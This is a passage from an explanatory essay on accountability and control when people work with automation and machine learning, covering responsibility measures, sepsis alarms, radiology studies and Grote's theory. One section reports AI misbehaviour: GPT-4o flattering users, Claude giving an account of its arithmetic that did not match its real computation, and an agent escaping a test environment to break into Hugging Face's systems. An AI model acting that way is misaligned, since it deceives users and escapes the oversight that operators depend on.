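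A score of 0 can also mislead. Imagine a radiologist who would find every tumour unaided and who uses a program that also finds every tumour. She scores 0 because she always agrees with the program, even though someone who knew her decisions would learn nothing more from the program either. The formula credits the program with everything they have in common. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) instead defines the human share as the proportion of the output's information attributable to the person's input. Under that definition, the radiologist would score 1 if her own reading of the scan were treated as the input.

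*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses how researchers should disclose their use of AI, argues that a percentage split between human and machine has no stable meaning unless one specifies what quantity it measures. For example, the operator with the die changed 10 per cent of the decisions, accounted for 47 per cent of the uncertainty, and made the results worse.

### How good automation reduces the share

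Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the decision to fire to an operator. The operator and the automation each have a sensitivity, which is how well they can tell targets from non-targets. When the automation is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, a rational operator's share is below 20 per cent, and at three times it is close to zero. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40 to 60 per cent if both are good and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor.

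The operator's share can also rise when the operator and the designers disagree about which mistakes are worse, because the operator then has reason to discount even very accurate advice. In one calculation with automation far superior to the operator, a large disagreement raised that share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

The score is the same whether the weapon waits for the operator's approval (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) or fires unless he stops it (level 6), as long as he has enough time. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be futile. A weapon could comply with the US and British policies they reviewed even if its operator contributed almost nothing to the outcome.

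### The cheese factory

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to an Israeli dairy. When one of its 30 milk containers runs empty, a sensor sets off an alert in the control room, and the operator presses a button to flush the container with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports a container as empty when it still holds milk. Pressing the button then ruins the milk. The operator can instead walk to the container, climb a ladder and look inside, which takes about 15 minutes.

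Only about one alert in 4,000 is false. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container held milk about nine times out of ten. Because false alerts are so rare, the container is empty 99.8 per cent of the time even when an operator thinks it still holds milk. Flushing a container that holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and checking an empty one costs 750 shekels in lost production. When an operator doubts the alert, the expected cost is therefore about 748 shekels for checking and about 11 for flushing. A rational operator always presses the button to flush, so his calculated share is 0.

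The researchers also asked five people at the dairy to judge three imaginary incidents. In one, an operator obeyed a false alert and destroyed about 2,000 litres of milk in a container that the shift supervisor had filled half an hour earlier. The control-room operator among the five thought his imaginary colleague bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the colleague fully responsible, and the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker gave similar answers. In another incident, the operator went to check an alert and found that it was correct, and three of the five held him responsible for the delay. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, but they suggest that an operator there could be blamed both for trusting an alert and for doubting it.

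The managers may have been right about the ruined milk. The score of 0 is an average over all alerts, but they were judging a single alert, about a container that normally lasts four hours and had been full half an hour earlier. At the dairy's prices, checking is worthwhile once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13 per cent. Anyone who knew when the container was last filled would probably have put the chance higher than that. The supervisor knew but was out of the room, and complained that the operator should have called. A display of filling times would have given the operator the transparency he lacked, and his score would no longer have been exactly 0.

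### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

Real operators are not perfectly rational, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model on students. In the first experiment, 60 students played factory inspectors. They saw a series of rectangles and had to decide whether each was an intact item or a defective one. Defective items tended to be taller. An automatic aid showed its classification with a red or green light. For half the students, the heights of intact and defective items overlapped heavily, which made those students poor judges. For the other half, the heights overlapped less. Every student did 100 trials with a poor aid, which was right 69 per cent of the time, and 100 with a good one, which was right 87 per cent of the time. The first 50 trials with each aid were practice.

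The second experiment had 30 students, all poor judges. They used the good aid from the first experiment and an overcautious version of it, which caught almost every defect but also flagged 65 per cent of the intact items. In both experiments, Douer and Meyer calculated the share a rational inspector would have, measured the students' actual share from their decisions, and asked the students to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7.

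| Inspector and aid | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor judge, poor aid | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor judge, good aid | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good judge, poor aid | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good judge, good aid | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Poor judge, good aid (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Poor judge, overcautious aid (second experiment) | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

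Across the six conditions, the model predicted the measured shares well, with a correlation of 0.98. Measured and felt responsibility had a correlation of 0.94. People apparently have a fair sense of when they are contributing little, although their ratings depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on what they actually contributed.

The error was large when poor judges had a good aid. They relied too much on their own judgement, and their measured share was almost four times the calculated one. In the first experiment, they also distinguished intact from defective items less well than the aid did alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light. The result was much the same as for the operator with the die, although these inspectors were not guessing. A regulator who saw only the 46 per cent might conclude that they had a meaningful role, when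 their contribution was largely to overrule correct advice.

In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) had another 60 students work in pairs, with one inspecting and the other watching. All the inspectors were poor judges, and their measured shares were 81 per cent with the poor aid and 49 per cent with the good one. The inspectors rated their own responsibility at 4.5 with the poor aid and 2.5 with the good one. The observers' ratings of the inspectors differed less between the two aids, at 4.2 and 3.1. Douer and Meyer think a manager further from the work might make even less allowance for the quality of the system, which would help explain how moral crumple zones form.

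That is plausible, but the observers may not have been mistaken. The inspectors did contribute far more with the good aid than a rational person would have, and nobody can convert a rating of 3.1 out of 7 into a percentage. All the participants were engineering students, and 40 per cent of the items were defective. Where faults are rare, complacency would probably reduce the operator's share.

### Judging a single decision

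A forum usually wants to know about one event, but the ResQu share is not defined for a single event. It is calculated from entropy, which depends on how often different events occur, so someone has to observe the system for a long time or know its probabilities in advance. The system also has to stay the same during the observation, which it doesn't if the operator is learning or getting tired, or if an alarm becomes less reliable as its data change.

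Psychologists have used another measure that does apply to single events. It gives a person a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that person's action to decide the outcome. The milk at the dairy would have been saved if the operator had not pressed the button, so N is 0 and he scores 1. On the ResQu model he scores 0. Both scores are correct, because his action decided the outcome that morning, even though a rational operator adds nothing to the sensor over thousands of alerts. Douer and Meyer don't use the psychologists' measure because a designer needs to know how much the operator contributes over many alerts, but an investigator may well care more about the effect of his action in the single event.

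Douer and Meyer (2023) later proposed two measures for investigators in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. One is the person's share of the information behind a decision. In their example, a system reports a fault, and its report alone implies a 72 per cent chance that the fault is real. The operator's own observation implies a 1 per cent chance, and the two together imply 8 per cent. Because the combined figure is much closer to the operator's than to the system's, the operator's share of the information is high, at 79 per cent.

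The other measure is how reasonable the action was, given what the operator knew and the costs of each mistake. The operator in the example ignored the report of a fault that turned out to be real, but he gets the top score of 1 because a fault was unlikely on the evidence he had. This is much closer to what a fair forum would ask. However, the score of an inferior action falls exponentially with the extra cost it was expected to cause, so it depends on the unit of cost. A dairy operator who doubted an alert and went to check would score almost 0 if costs are in shekels and about 0.48 if they are in thousands of shekels. Until someone settles the scale, a court should not rely on intermediate scores.

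### The decision to install the system

All these measures treat the automation's design as given. But somebody at the dairy or its suppliers chose a sensor that typically fails by reporting milk as missing, and a button that pumps in detergent without a second check. The ResQu formula attributes the effects of those choices to the automation, which cannot be held accountable. A low score for the operator is therefore a good reason to doubt that he should be blamed, at least if he had little chance to do better, but it does not identify who should be.

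*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) also assigns blame for the choice to deploy an AI system, in this case one that decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. The blame for deploying it is the increase in the probability of a wrong decision, compared with leaving every case to the person, discounted if the system saves money. Responsibility for a particular error depends on whether a person working alone would also have made it. If not, the AI and whoever designed the rule for passing cases on are responsible. They are also responsible if the person would have made the same error but never saw the case, because a responsible system should have passed it on.

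This gives the designer a share of the responsibility, which the ResQu model does not. But an AI cannot explain itself to a forum and face consequences, so some person or company would have to take on its share. If the AI passes the case to a person and she makes an error that she would also have made alone, she bears all the responsibility. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin describe such errors as beyond the abilities of both the person and the AI, so she would answer for a mistake that, by their definition, she could not have avoided.

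## Why learned components widen the gap

All the problems described so far can arise with software that engineers wrote by hand. The software on flight 72 had a faulty rule that engineers could find and rewrite, but a learned component may have no such rule. A learned component's results can also get worse even if nobody changes it, while the operator's duties usually stay the same. Developers lose some control too, so moving accountability from the operator to the developer does not necessarily close the gap.

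### Behaviour without a specification

An expert system, an older kind of AI, stores its knowledge as explicit rules. If a program for diagnosing engine faults gives bad advice, an engineer can find the rule responsible and correct it. A neural network, a common kind of learned component, instead stores what it has learned across all its adjustable numbers, called weights. Matthias pointed out in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that an engineer can give a network test inputs and observe its outputs, but cannot look up what it has learned or, more importantly, what it has not.

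Developers therefore lose transparency along with users. *Working and Organizing in the Age of the Learning Algorithm* (Faraj, Pachidi and Sayegh, 2018) gives the example of Twitter, which Occupy Wall Street activists accused of keeping their protest off its list of trending topics. Twitter's engineers insisted that there had been no censorship. They could explain the code they had written but not why this topic had failed to make the list, so nobody could check their claim.

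Learned behaviour is also harder to correct. When Google's image-recognition software classified black people as gorillas, the company reportedly responded by blocking that category of image. Grote and colleagues note that it remained unclear whether the developers could not find a more complete solution, lacked the resources to look for one, or had some other reason for the block. The developers could still influence the system, but only in a very crude way.

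People often turn to machine learning because they cannot specify the task. An engineer can require a relief valve to open above a certain pressure, and an inspector can check that it does. Nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like, including people in wheelchairs, in costume or half hidden behind a van, so the developers of a self-driving car supply examples instead. Engineers, a doctor, a lawyer and a philosopher studied this problem together in *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019). They speak of a "semantic gap" where the normal conditions for a complete specification are missing. They distinguish it from a responsibility gap, where the normal conditions for holding people morally responsible are missing, and a liability gap, where the normal conditions for compensating victims are missing.

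The semantic gap makes the other two more likely. If the car fails to detect a man in a costume, it has broken no written requirement, so a forum judging the developers has to decide for itself how many costumes they should have anticipated.

### The same alarm with different patients

A learned component can also become less useful because the people it serves have changed. Suppose a hospital ward has an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alarm has a *sensitivity* of 90 per cent, in the medical sense that it sounds for 90 per cent of the patients who are ill. Its *specificity* is 95 per cent, which means that it stays silent for 95 per cent of those who are not. The chance that an alert is right also depends on the *prevalence*, the proportion of patients who are ill:

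share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For 10,000 patients, the results are as follows:

| | 10% of patients ill | 1% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 900 | 90 |
| False alerts | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 67% | 15% |

Nobody changed the code, and the nurse still has a duty to respond to every alert. Most of her trips to the bedside are now wasted, though the fall in total alerts from 1,350 to 585 might look like an improvement at first. She neglects other patients if she keeps making these trips, but she will have to answer for the ill patients she misses if she starts to ignore the alarm. She needs to know the prevalence to judge an alert, and the alarm does not display it.

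This arithmetic applies equally to a thermometer with a fixed threshold, but with machine learning the sensitivity and specificity can change as well. A model uses whatever patterns distinguished ill patients from healthy ones in its training data, and new patients may show the same patterns for a different reason. If 10 per cent of patients are ill but the specificity drops to 85 per cent, false alerts triple to 1,350 and only 40 per cent of alerts are right. A doctor can work out in advance which patients a thermometer will misclassify, but the hospital may not find out which patients a neural network misclassifies until it is in use.

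The University of Michigan's hospital had a similar problem with a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital deactivated the model in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its patients and the model was producing spurious alerts. Andrew Wong and colleagues counted the model's alerts at 24 US hospitals and found that they rose by 43 per cent in the weeks after Covid-19 arrived, although the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, since Covid patients can develop sepsis too.

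The model had also performed poorly before the pandemic. Wong and colleagues also tested it on about 38,000 earlier stays at the Michigan hospital, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were right. Until then, clinicians there had to work with the alarm without any published evidence of how well it performed at their hospital.

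Developers usually test a model on examples held back from its training data. This assumes that the model will meet the same mix of cases in service. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) notes that this assumption is often false. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) reports a study of managers at a large US hospital as they tried out five AI tools for radiology, all with high published accuracy. None met expectations. A tool for outlining brain tumours included half the scalp and missed the important parts of the tumour.

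The managers had their own experts supply the correct answers, and for one tool they also reclassified an enlarged heart from abnormal to normal. So the poor results may partly reflect disagreement between radiologists at different hospitals. Even so, the published figures did not reliably show how the tools would perform on this hospital's patients and by its standards.

### Models that change in use

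Some models keep learning after delivery. Matthias's example is a control system for sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey office tower. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the system learns to leave idle lifts waiting there, and it must unlearn this afterwards. Identical systems installed in two towers will soon behave differently. The building manager could never predict what the lifts would do on a particular morning, and once the systems have adapted to their buildings, the manufacturer can't either.

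Other models change only when the developer releases a new version. The developer can test it first, but users may suddenly be unable to predict what the model will do. A nurse might have learned over a year that the sepsis alarm goes off too readily for patients who have just had surgery. After an update, she may be wrong to discount those alerts, and she may not know about the update. Updates also complicate accident investigations, because investigators need the version that was running at the time.

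Users can also change a model without meaning to. Suppose the hospital retrains its alarm on its own records. When 1 per cent of patients are ill, 90 of the 585 alerts are correct. But the nurse responds quickly, and a third of those 90 patients recover before anyone records a diagnosis of sepsis. The records therefore show 60 correct alerts and 525 false ones, or about 10 per cent correct instead of 15. Retraining on these records teaches the alarm not to alert for patients like the ones she saved. She has influenced its next version, but without the transparency or predictability she would need to control it.

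Users sometimes change a learned system's behaviour on purpose. Faraj and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on social media and began producing racist and misogynist messages. The case involved both forms of the accountability-control gap, because Microsoft had to answer for behaviour that anonymous strangers had helped to shape, and those strangers answered to nobody.

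### Parts from different firms

A hospital that buys a program for drafting discharge letters may depend on a chain of companies. One collects text, another trains a large general-purpose model (the base model) on it, and a third builds the letter-writing application on top. The hospital configures the application, and a doctor signs the letters. Grote and colleagues also count "knowledge brokers", who interpret a system's output for the people who use it, as part of such supply chains.

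Each party controls something the others need. The application firm can change its instructions to the base model and check the letters, but it usually cannot retrain the model or inspect the training data. The base-model company can retrain the model and inspect the data, but it may never see a discharge letter. It may have collected the data from the internet, where it had no control over what people wrote. If the letters start leaving out patients' allergies after the base model changes, the doctor is the first person who could notice, but will probably hear about the change after everyone else.

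Conventional products have suppliers too. Airbus, for example, did not make the unit that sent false readings on flight 72. But aircraft manufacturers give their suppliers detailed specifications, so investigators can check which part failed to meet its specification. A base model rarely comes with a specification that would let them determine whether the model or the application is at fault for a missing allergy. The semantic gap therefore makes Bovens's problem of many hands harder to solve, because investigators can know what each company did and still be unable to tell which one did its work badly.

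### Matthias's argument

Matthias, who worked as a programmer before he turned to philosophy, drew a strong conclusion from the way machines learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose among suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by listing what the machine will do. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because candles are not supposed to explode.
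3. A machine that learns in use acquires behaviour that no manual can list, so its operator cannot foresee what it will do.
4. The manufacturer cannot foresee it either, because it depends on what the machine encounters after delivery. Nor can the manufacturer remove every error, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.
5. Often nobody can supervise the machine closely enough to catch its errors. It may be too fast, have information that people lack, or work where no expert is available.
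6. For some of the machine's actions, then, nobody has enough control to be justly responsible.

Matthias calls these cases the responsibility gap. He thinks society cannot avoid them by giving up such machines, because simpler programs cannot handle tasks like traffic control or planetary exploration. In one of his examples, a vehicle on Mars learns from its own pictures which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command. The programmer can reply that the method was suitable and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle gathered the decisive data on Mars.

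The argument is strongest for machines like this one, which keep learning where their makers cannot observe them. It is much weaker for another of his examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. Its developers deliberately made it more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a cancer, so they knew about that limitation in advance and could have defended the choice to a patient who was falsely alarmed.

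Matthias also sets a demanding standard for prediction. He concedes that a manufacturer may know how often its lifts go wrong, but dismisses such statistics because they do not rule out an error in a particular case. Yet a manufacturer who knows that the system sometimes strands a passenger can add a hand-written rule that nobody waits more than five minutes. Engineers call such limits an operating envelope. If the manufacturer leaves out the rule and, as in Matthias's example, an executive waits half an hour on the 34th floor, it seems fair to ask the manufacturer why. Matthias accepts something similar when he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

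He is also too optimistic about conventional software when he writes that its errors can always be identified and fixed, and that the programmer can explain how every detail works. Airbus's engineers missed the flaw in flight 72's hand-written software for years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* bases the argument on growing complexity as well as declining control, which would mean the gap opened long before neural networks were common.

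The article attracted little notice at first. In The Irish Times (2023), the legal scholar John Danaher recalls it as "an obscure article in an obscure journal" that researchers took up widely as tools like ChatGPT spread. By then Matthias was arguing that closing the gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple. His argument emphasized the power of the people who own the machines, which the 2004 article hardly discussed. Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap.

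### Radiologists and unexplained results

Matthias reasoned from imagined cases, whereas Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied professionals who had to answer for decisions made with learned components. They spent ten months in a large US hospital, observed 40 radiologists in three departments, and recorded more than a thousand diagnoses. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at an AI tool's result. All three tools in the study used neural networks, and none showed how it reached its results.

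In each department, the tool disagreed with the radiologist in most of the cases observed, which left the radiologist less certain. One radiologist thought no colleague would look less closely at a scan because of the AI, since "at the end of the day, you're still responsible". The departments dealt with the disagreements differently.

The radiologists who looked for lung cancer investigated the tool's marks. They zoomed in on the marked spot, changed the contrast, followed the tissue through neighbouring images and compared older scans. They often changed their minds, and when they overruled the tool they were more confident in their diagnosis. One called the tool "mission-critical". The radiologists who looked for breast cancer each had over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case. They looked at the marks quickly and usually dismissed them.

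The third group estimated children's bone age by comparing a single hand X-ray with a book of standard images at one-year intervals. The tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months. The radiologists could not tell how it arrived at such precise figures, even after looking at the X-ray again, and they rarely changed their opinion.

All the radiologists had influence, since they could overrule the tool, but they lacked transparency about its reasoning. The lung specialists made up for this with detailed scans and enough time to examine them. That suggests a hospital can restore some of the control that an opaque tool takes away, but doing so takes time, and hospitals often buy these tools to save time. Lebovitz and colleagues had no long-term results, so we can't tell from their study which department served its patients best. The breast radiologists may have been right to ignore a tool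 that marked so much harmless tissue.

Zerilli and colleagues worry about the opposite reaction, complacency. They expect it to carry over from older automation to learned systems, especially when a system is reliable but imperfect. Users stay alert when a system is unreliable, and their inattention does little harm when it is nearly perfect, because it makes so few errors. One of the researchers' examples is a program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that rates the risk to children when someone calls a child-welfare hotline. Staff there felt tempted to adjust their own estimates to match the program's. Zerilli and colleagues recommend that, in most high-stakes decisions, organisations use such tools only if they are significantly better than human experts.

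The breast radiologists fit this account, because they had seen too many useless marks to become complacent. Making a tool better than the experts might reduce the total harm from over-reliance, but it does not remove the accountability-control gap. The person who signs off on the result still answers for the rare error, and has even less chance of catching it.

Researchers in medicine disagree about what to do. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that medical AI should let practitioners understand how it reaches its recommendations, so they can decide whether to change their own. Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar would rather give AI and radiologists separate roles. Rajpurkar described the present position as "stuck between distrust and dependence" in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Separate roles would spare radiologists from answering for results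 they cannot check, but someone else would have to answer for the AI's work.

### Developers surprised by their own systems

Even the companies that build large language models have described being surprised by them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its routine tests had looked good and that users in a trial had seemed to like the update. It believed that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check.

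OpenAI had failed to predict the model's behaviour but still had influence over it, as the withdrawal showed. Some of its expert testers had also warned that the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because the quantitative results were good. A forum would not need to understand the model's weights to ask OpenAI's managers to justify that decision.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes tools that Anthropic's researchers built to trace the computation inside their model Claude. The researchers expected to find that Claude didn't plan ahead when it wrote rhyming verse, but they found that it chose possible rhymes before starting the line. They also traced how it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it instead described the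 schoolbook method of carrying the one.

This is a problem for visibility. A doctor who asks a language model to explain its advice may get a clear account that does not match how the model produced the advice, and may pass that account on to a patient in good faith. The tracing tools are not yet a practical solution. Anthropic said that the tools captured only a fraction of the computation, and that a person could need several hours to analyse a short prompt.

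When a model works as an agent, with tools that let it act on other computers, its unexpected behavior can have effects outside the company. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an OpenAI security test in July 2026 in which an agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had instructed the agent to exploit security flaws and had reduced its safeguards, so DeBardeleben looks for accountability in the design of the test rather than in the agent.

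Companies choose which of their failures to describe, so these accounts cannot show how often models surprise their developers. The accounts do show that it happens to developers with more money and expertise than almost anyone else. A hospital or small software firm that builds on these models can hardly expect to predict their behavior better.

### Older software, frozen models and readable models

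The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote about weak accountability for software well before neural networks were in common use. *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) identifies four causes: many people contribute to a program, developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it. One of her cases is the Therac-25, a conventionally programmed radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987.

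In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) likewise doubt that opaque models are the only problem, or that they make accountability impossible. They imagine a personnel officer who ranks job applicants with software that is unsuitable for the post. Her managers encourage her to use it, and she has too little training to know its limits and too little time to assess the applicants herself. She could not properly justify her ranking, whether or not the software used a neural network.

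These are good reasons to think that machine learning didn't create the gap, but they don't show that machine learning makes no difference to it. Investigators eventually found the Therac-25's faults, one of which occurred when an operator corrected the treatment settings very quickly. Other engineers could then check the explanation and learn from it. Specialists in safety engineering take a similar middle position. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, in *The Safety of Autonomy*, hold that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but need additional methods, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, find that gaps remain to be closed before such systems can be assured as well as conventional ones.

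Another objection is that a developer can freeze a model and then test it far more thoroughly than anyone could test a person. The tools in the radiology studies were frozen, because US rules at the time did not let them learn after approval. If a frozen model makes no errors of a certain kind in *n* independent test cases, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 cases without an error. No radiologist could take a test that long, and her answers might vary anyway. According to Lebovitz and colleagues, estimates of bone age vary even when the same radiologist assesses the same image twice.

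This is a real advantage, and for models that do not learn in use it answers much of Matthias's argument. But 3/*n* holds only if the test cases resemble the ones the model will be used on. Freezing a model keeps its response to each patient the same, but the patients can still change, as the Michigan hospital found within weeks.

Finally, developers do not always need a model that nobody can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that simple models often do as well, at least where the data consist of meaningful items such as age or number of previous offences. Her best-known example predicts that a defendant will be arrested again if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. On data from one Florida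 county, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose workings are secret.

A judge can read the rules in a readable model, notice that they penalise young men, and decide whether that is acceptable. Because the rules are learned from data, they may predict badly in another county, but a local official could see what to check. Readable models are harder to build for scans and other images, and nobody has a readable substitute for a large language model.

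Secrecy can also undo the benefit of a readable model. Epic's sepsis model used a form of logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted risk factors, and specialists could have examined it if the company had published it. A developer who sells an opaque model where a readable one would work as well, or who keeps a readable one secret, has chosen to deny users transparency, and users can fairly demand a reason.

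## Grote and colleagues: accountability should follow control

Developers and operators both lose control of learned components, so someone has to work out who should answer for them. Gudela Grote, a work psychologist at ETH Zürich, has long recommended finding out what each party can actually control and matching its accountability to that. In 2009 she argued for making the designers of automated systems more accountable and the operators less so. She and her colleagues extended the idea to machine learning in a theory published in the *Academy of Management Review* in 2026.

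### Motive and means

In outline, the argument runs:

1. Someone who controls a system can prevent harm, but may use that control only for their own benefit.
2. Someone who has to answer for a system's results has a motive to prevent harm, but may lack the means.
3. A person with only the means or only the motive will therefore not reduce risk reliably.
4. So risk falls when the people who control a system also answer for it, and nobody has to answer for what they cannot control.

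A doctor who must verify the results of the secret diagnostic program has the motive to prevent errors, but the company that sells the program has the means. The hospital could close the gap by, for example, giving the doctor an explanation of each result, enough time to check it, and permission to overrule the program. Or it could insist that the company answer for errors she can't detect.

The argument is stronger as a case for holding the company accountable than as a case for excusing the doctor. If both are accountable, the company has the motive and the means to prevent errors, and it isn't obvious that also holding the doctor accountable makes an error more likely. Grote and colleagues reply that accountability without control puts the doctor under stress and gives the company someone to pass the blame to.

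Grote (2023), in *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it is clear from Bovens's definition that accountability should always match control. But his definition concerns explaining one's conduct and does not mention control over results. Sullivan could explain everything he did on flight 72, including during the two seconds when the aircraft did not respond to his inputs. Justifying the rule therefore requires the argument about risk or a separate one about fairness.

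Accountability can also lead people to gain control they did not have. Grote argued in 2009 that making designers and operating companies answer for automation would force them to make it easier to control. If accountability followed only the control that people already had, a company could escape accountability by never testing its product. The rule that accountability should follow control works better if it includes control that someone could reasonably have obtained.

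### Evidence from factories, offices and laboratories

The best field evidence comes from manufacturing. *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance* (Wall, Corbett and colleagues, 1990) compared two ways of organising work on computer-controlled machines. Under "specialist control", operators ran and monitored the machines, and engineers dealt with problems. Under "operator control", the operators handled most problems themselves. Parker and Grote (2020) report in *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond* that the machines performed better and the operators had higher well-being under operator control, especially where problems were frequent and varied.

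This is good evidence for giving operators control, but it does not quite test the theory. The operators' responsibilities grew together with their control, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. Accountability may also have matched control when specialists were in charge, if the engineers who repaired the machines had to answer for the stoppages. Operator control may have worked better simply because the operators were standing next to the machine when it went wrong.

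Leach, Jackson and Wall (2001), whom Parker and Grote also cite, come closer to testing what control consists of. They studied operators of complex equipment whose employer had tried without success to give them more authority. The change began to work once feedback improved the operators' knowledge of the equipment, so influence had been of little use to them without transparency.

In two studies by Hall and colleagues (2006), people who felt more accountable at work reported more strain, unless they had a lot of autonomy in their jobs. Autonomy is broader than control over an outcome. A doctor may decide which tests to order and still not know how an AI tool reaches its results. Strain also differs from risk to patients, although an exhausted doctor probably makes more mistakes.

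In 1999, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on how people judge and decide when they expect to have to justify themselves. According to Grote and colleagues, the review found that feeling accountable reduced a bias only if people understood the bias and its effects. Accountability may have the same limit when people use AI. A radiologist who knows she will have to defend a diagnosis will probably look at the scan for longer, but she won't learn from the scan that her AI tool performs badly on patients from her hospital.

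None of these studies varied accountability and control separately and then counted errors or accidents. Such an experiment would need four groups: one with both, one with neither, one with only accountability, and one with only control. The theory predicts that the group with both will do best, and that its improvement over the group with neither will be greater than the improvements from accountability alone and control alone added together. If accountability improved results just as much for people without control as for people with it, the main argument for the rule would fail.

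### Comparing duties with control in a pharmacy

Boos and Grote had already turned the rule into a method for designers, which they tried on the prototype for detecting counterfeit medicines. They first asked developers, industry partners and pharmacy staff to describe, step by step, how they imagined the work. They combined the answers into a map of the process, in which receiving a delivery took 13 steps, with branches for missing products, surplus products and products too close to their expiry date. They used the map to list who would be accountable for what. Then they checked whether the person responsible for each duty had enough transparency, predictability and influence to carry it out.

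If a person lacks the control a duty requires, designers can change the duty, give the person more control, give the duty to somebody else, automate it, or move it to another point in the process. Giving it to somebody else helps only if that person has the control the first one lacked. Boos and Grote hold that if designers automate the duty, whoever designs and maintains the automation should answer for it.

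The pharmacy assistants were unsure what to do after an alert. One alternative to telling them the next steps was to have the system stop by itself and notify someone with the authority to restart it. The pharmacist would suit this role because the law already required one to be present and supervise. An outside authority would suit it less well because it could not take the suspicious package off the counter.

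Other mismatches concerned information. The system could make every sale visible to manufacturers and regulators, and pharmacists did not know who would be able to use the data. Boos and Grote suggested restricting access. They also foresaw that a legal duty to prove each check could make pharmacists focus on the proof instead of the medicine. If the radio tag on a package was genuine, a pharmacist might not notice that someone had tampered with the package.

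The hardest question was where to scan products. At the counter, an assistant already has to give the right product to the right customer, explain how to use it, record the sale and keep the customer's trust. Pharmacists feared that an alert in front of a customer would damage that trust, so they had another reason to prefer scanning in the back office. Yet they agreed with the designers and industry partners that, if security were the only concern, it would make sense to check products as they left the pharmacy.

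Moving the check to the back office would have matched the pharmacists' accountability to their control, but it would have been somewhat less safe, because nobody would catch a fake that reached the shelves after delivery. European regulators were already pressing for checks at the counter, and EU rules in force since 2019 require pharmacies to verify most prescription medicines when they supply them to the public. Designers could still have applied Boos and Grote's method to checks at the counter by giving assistants a discreet display and a clear procedure for replacing a suspect product. People can use the method to find a mismatch between accountability and control, but they still have to weigh the remedies against other aims, such as safety.

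Boos and Grote acknowledge that giving people more control does not settle conflicts of interest. They tried the method on one early research project, in which Boos took part. The system was a prototype, so they could not find out whether better alignment would have kept more counterfeits from patients.

### Taking the person out of the loop

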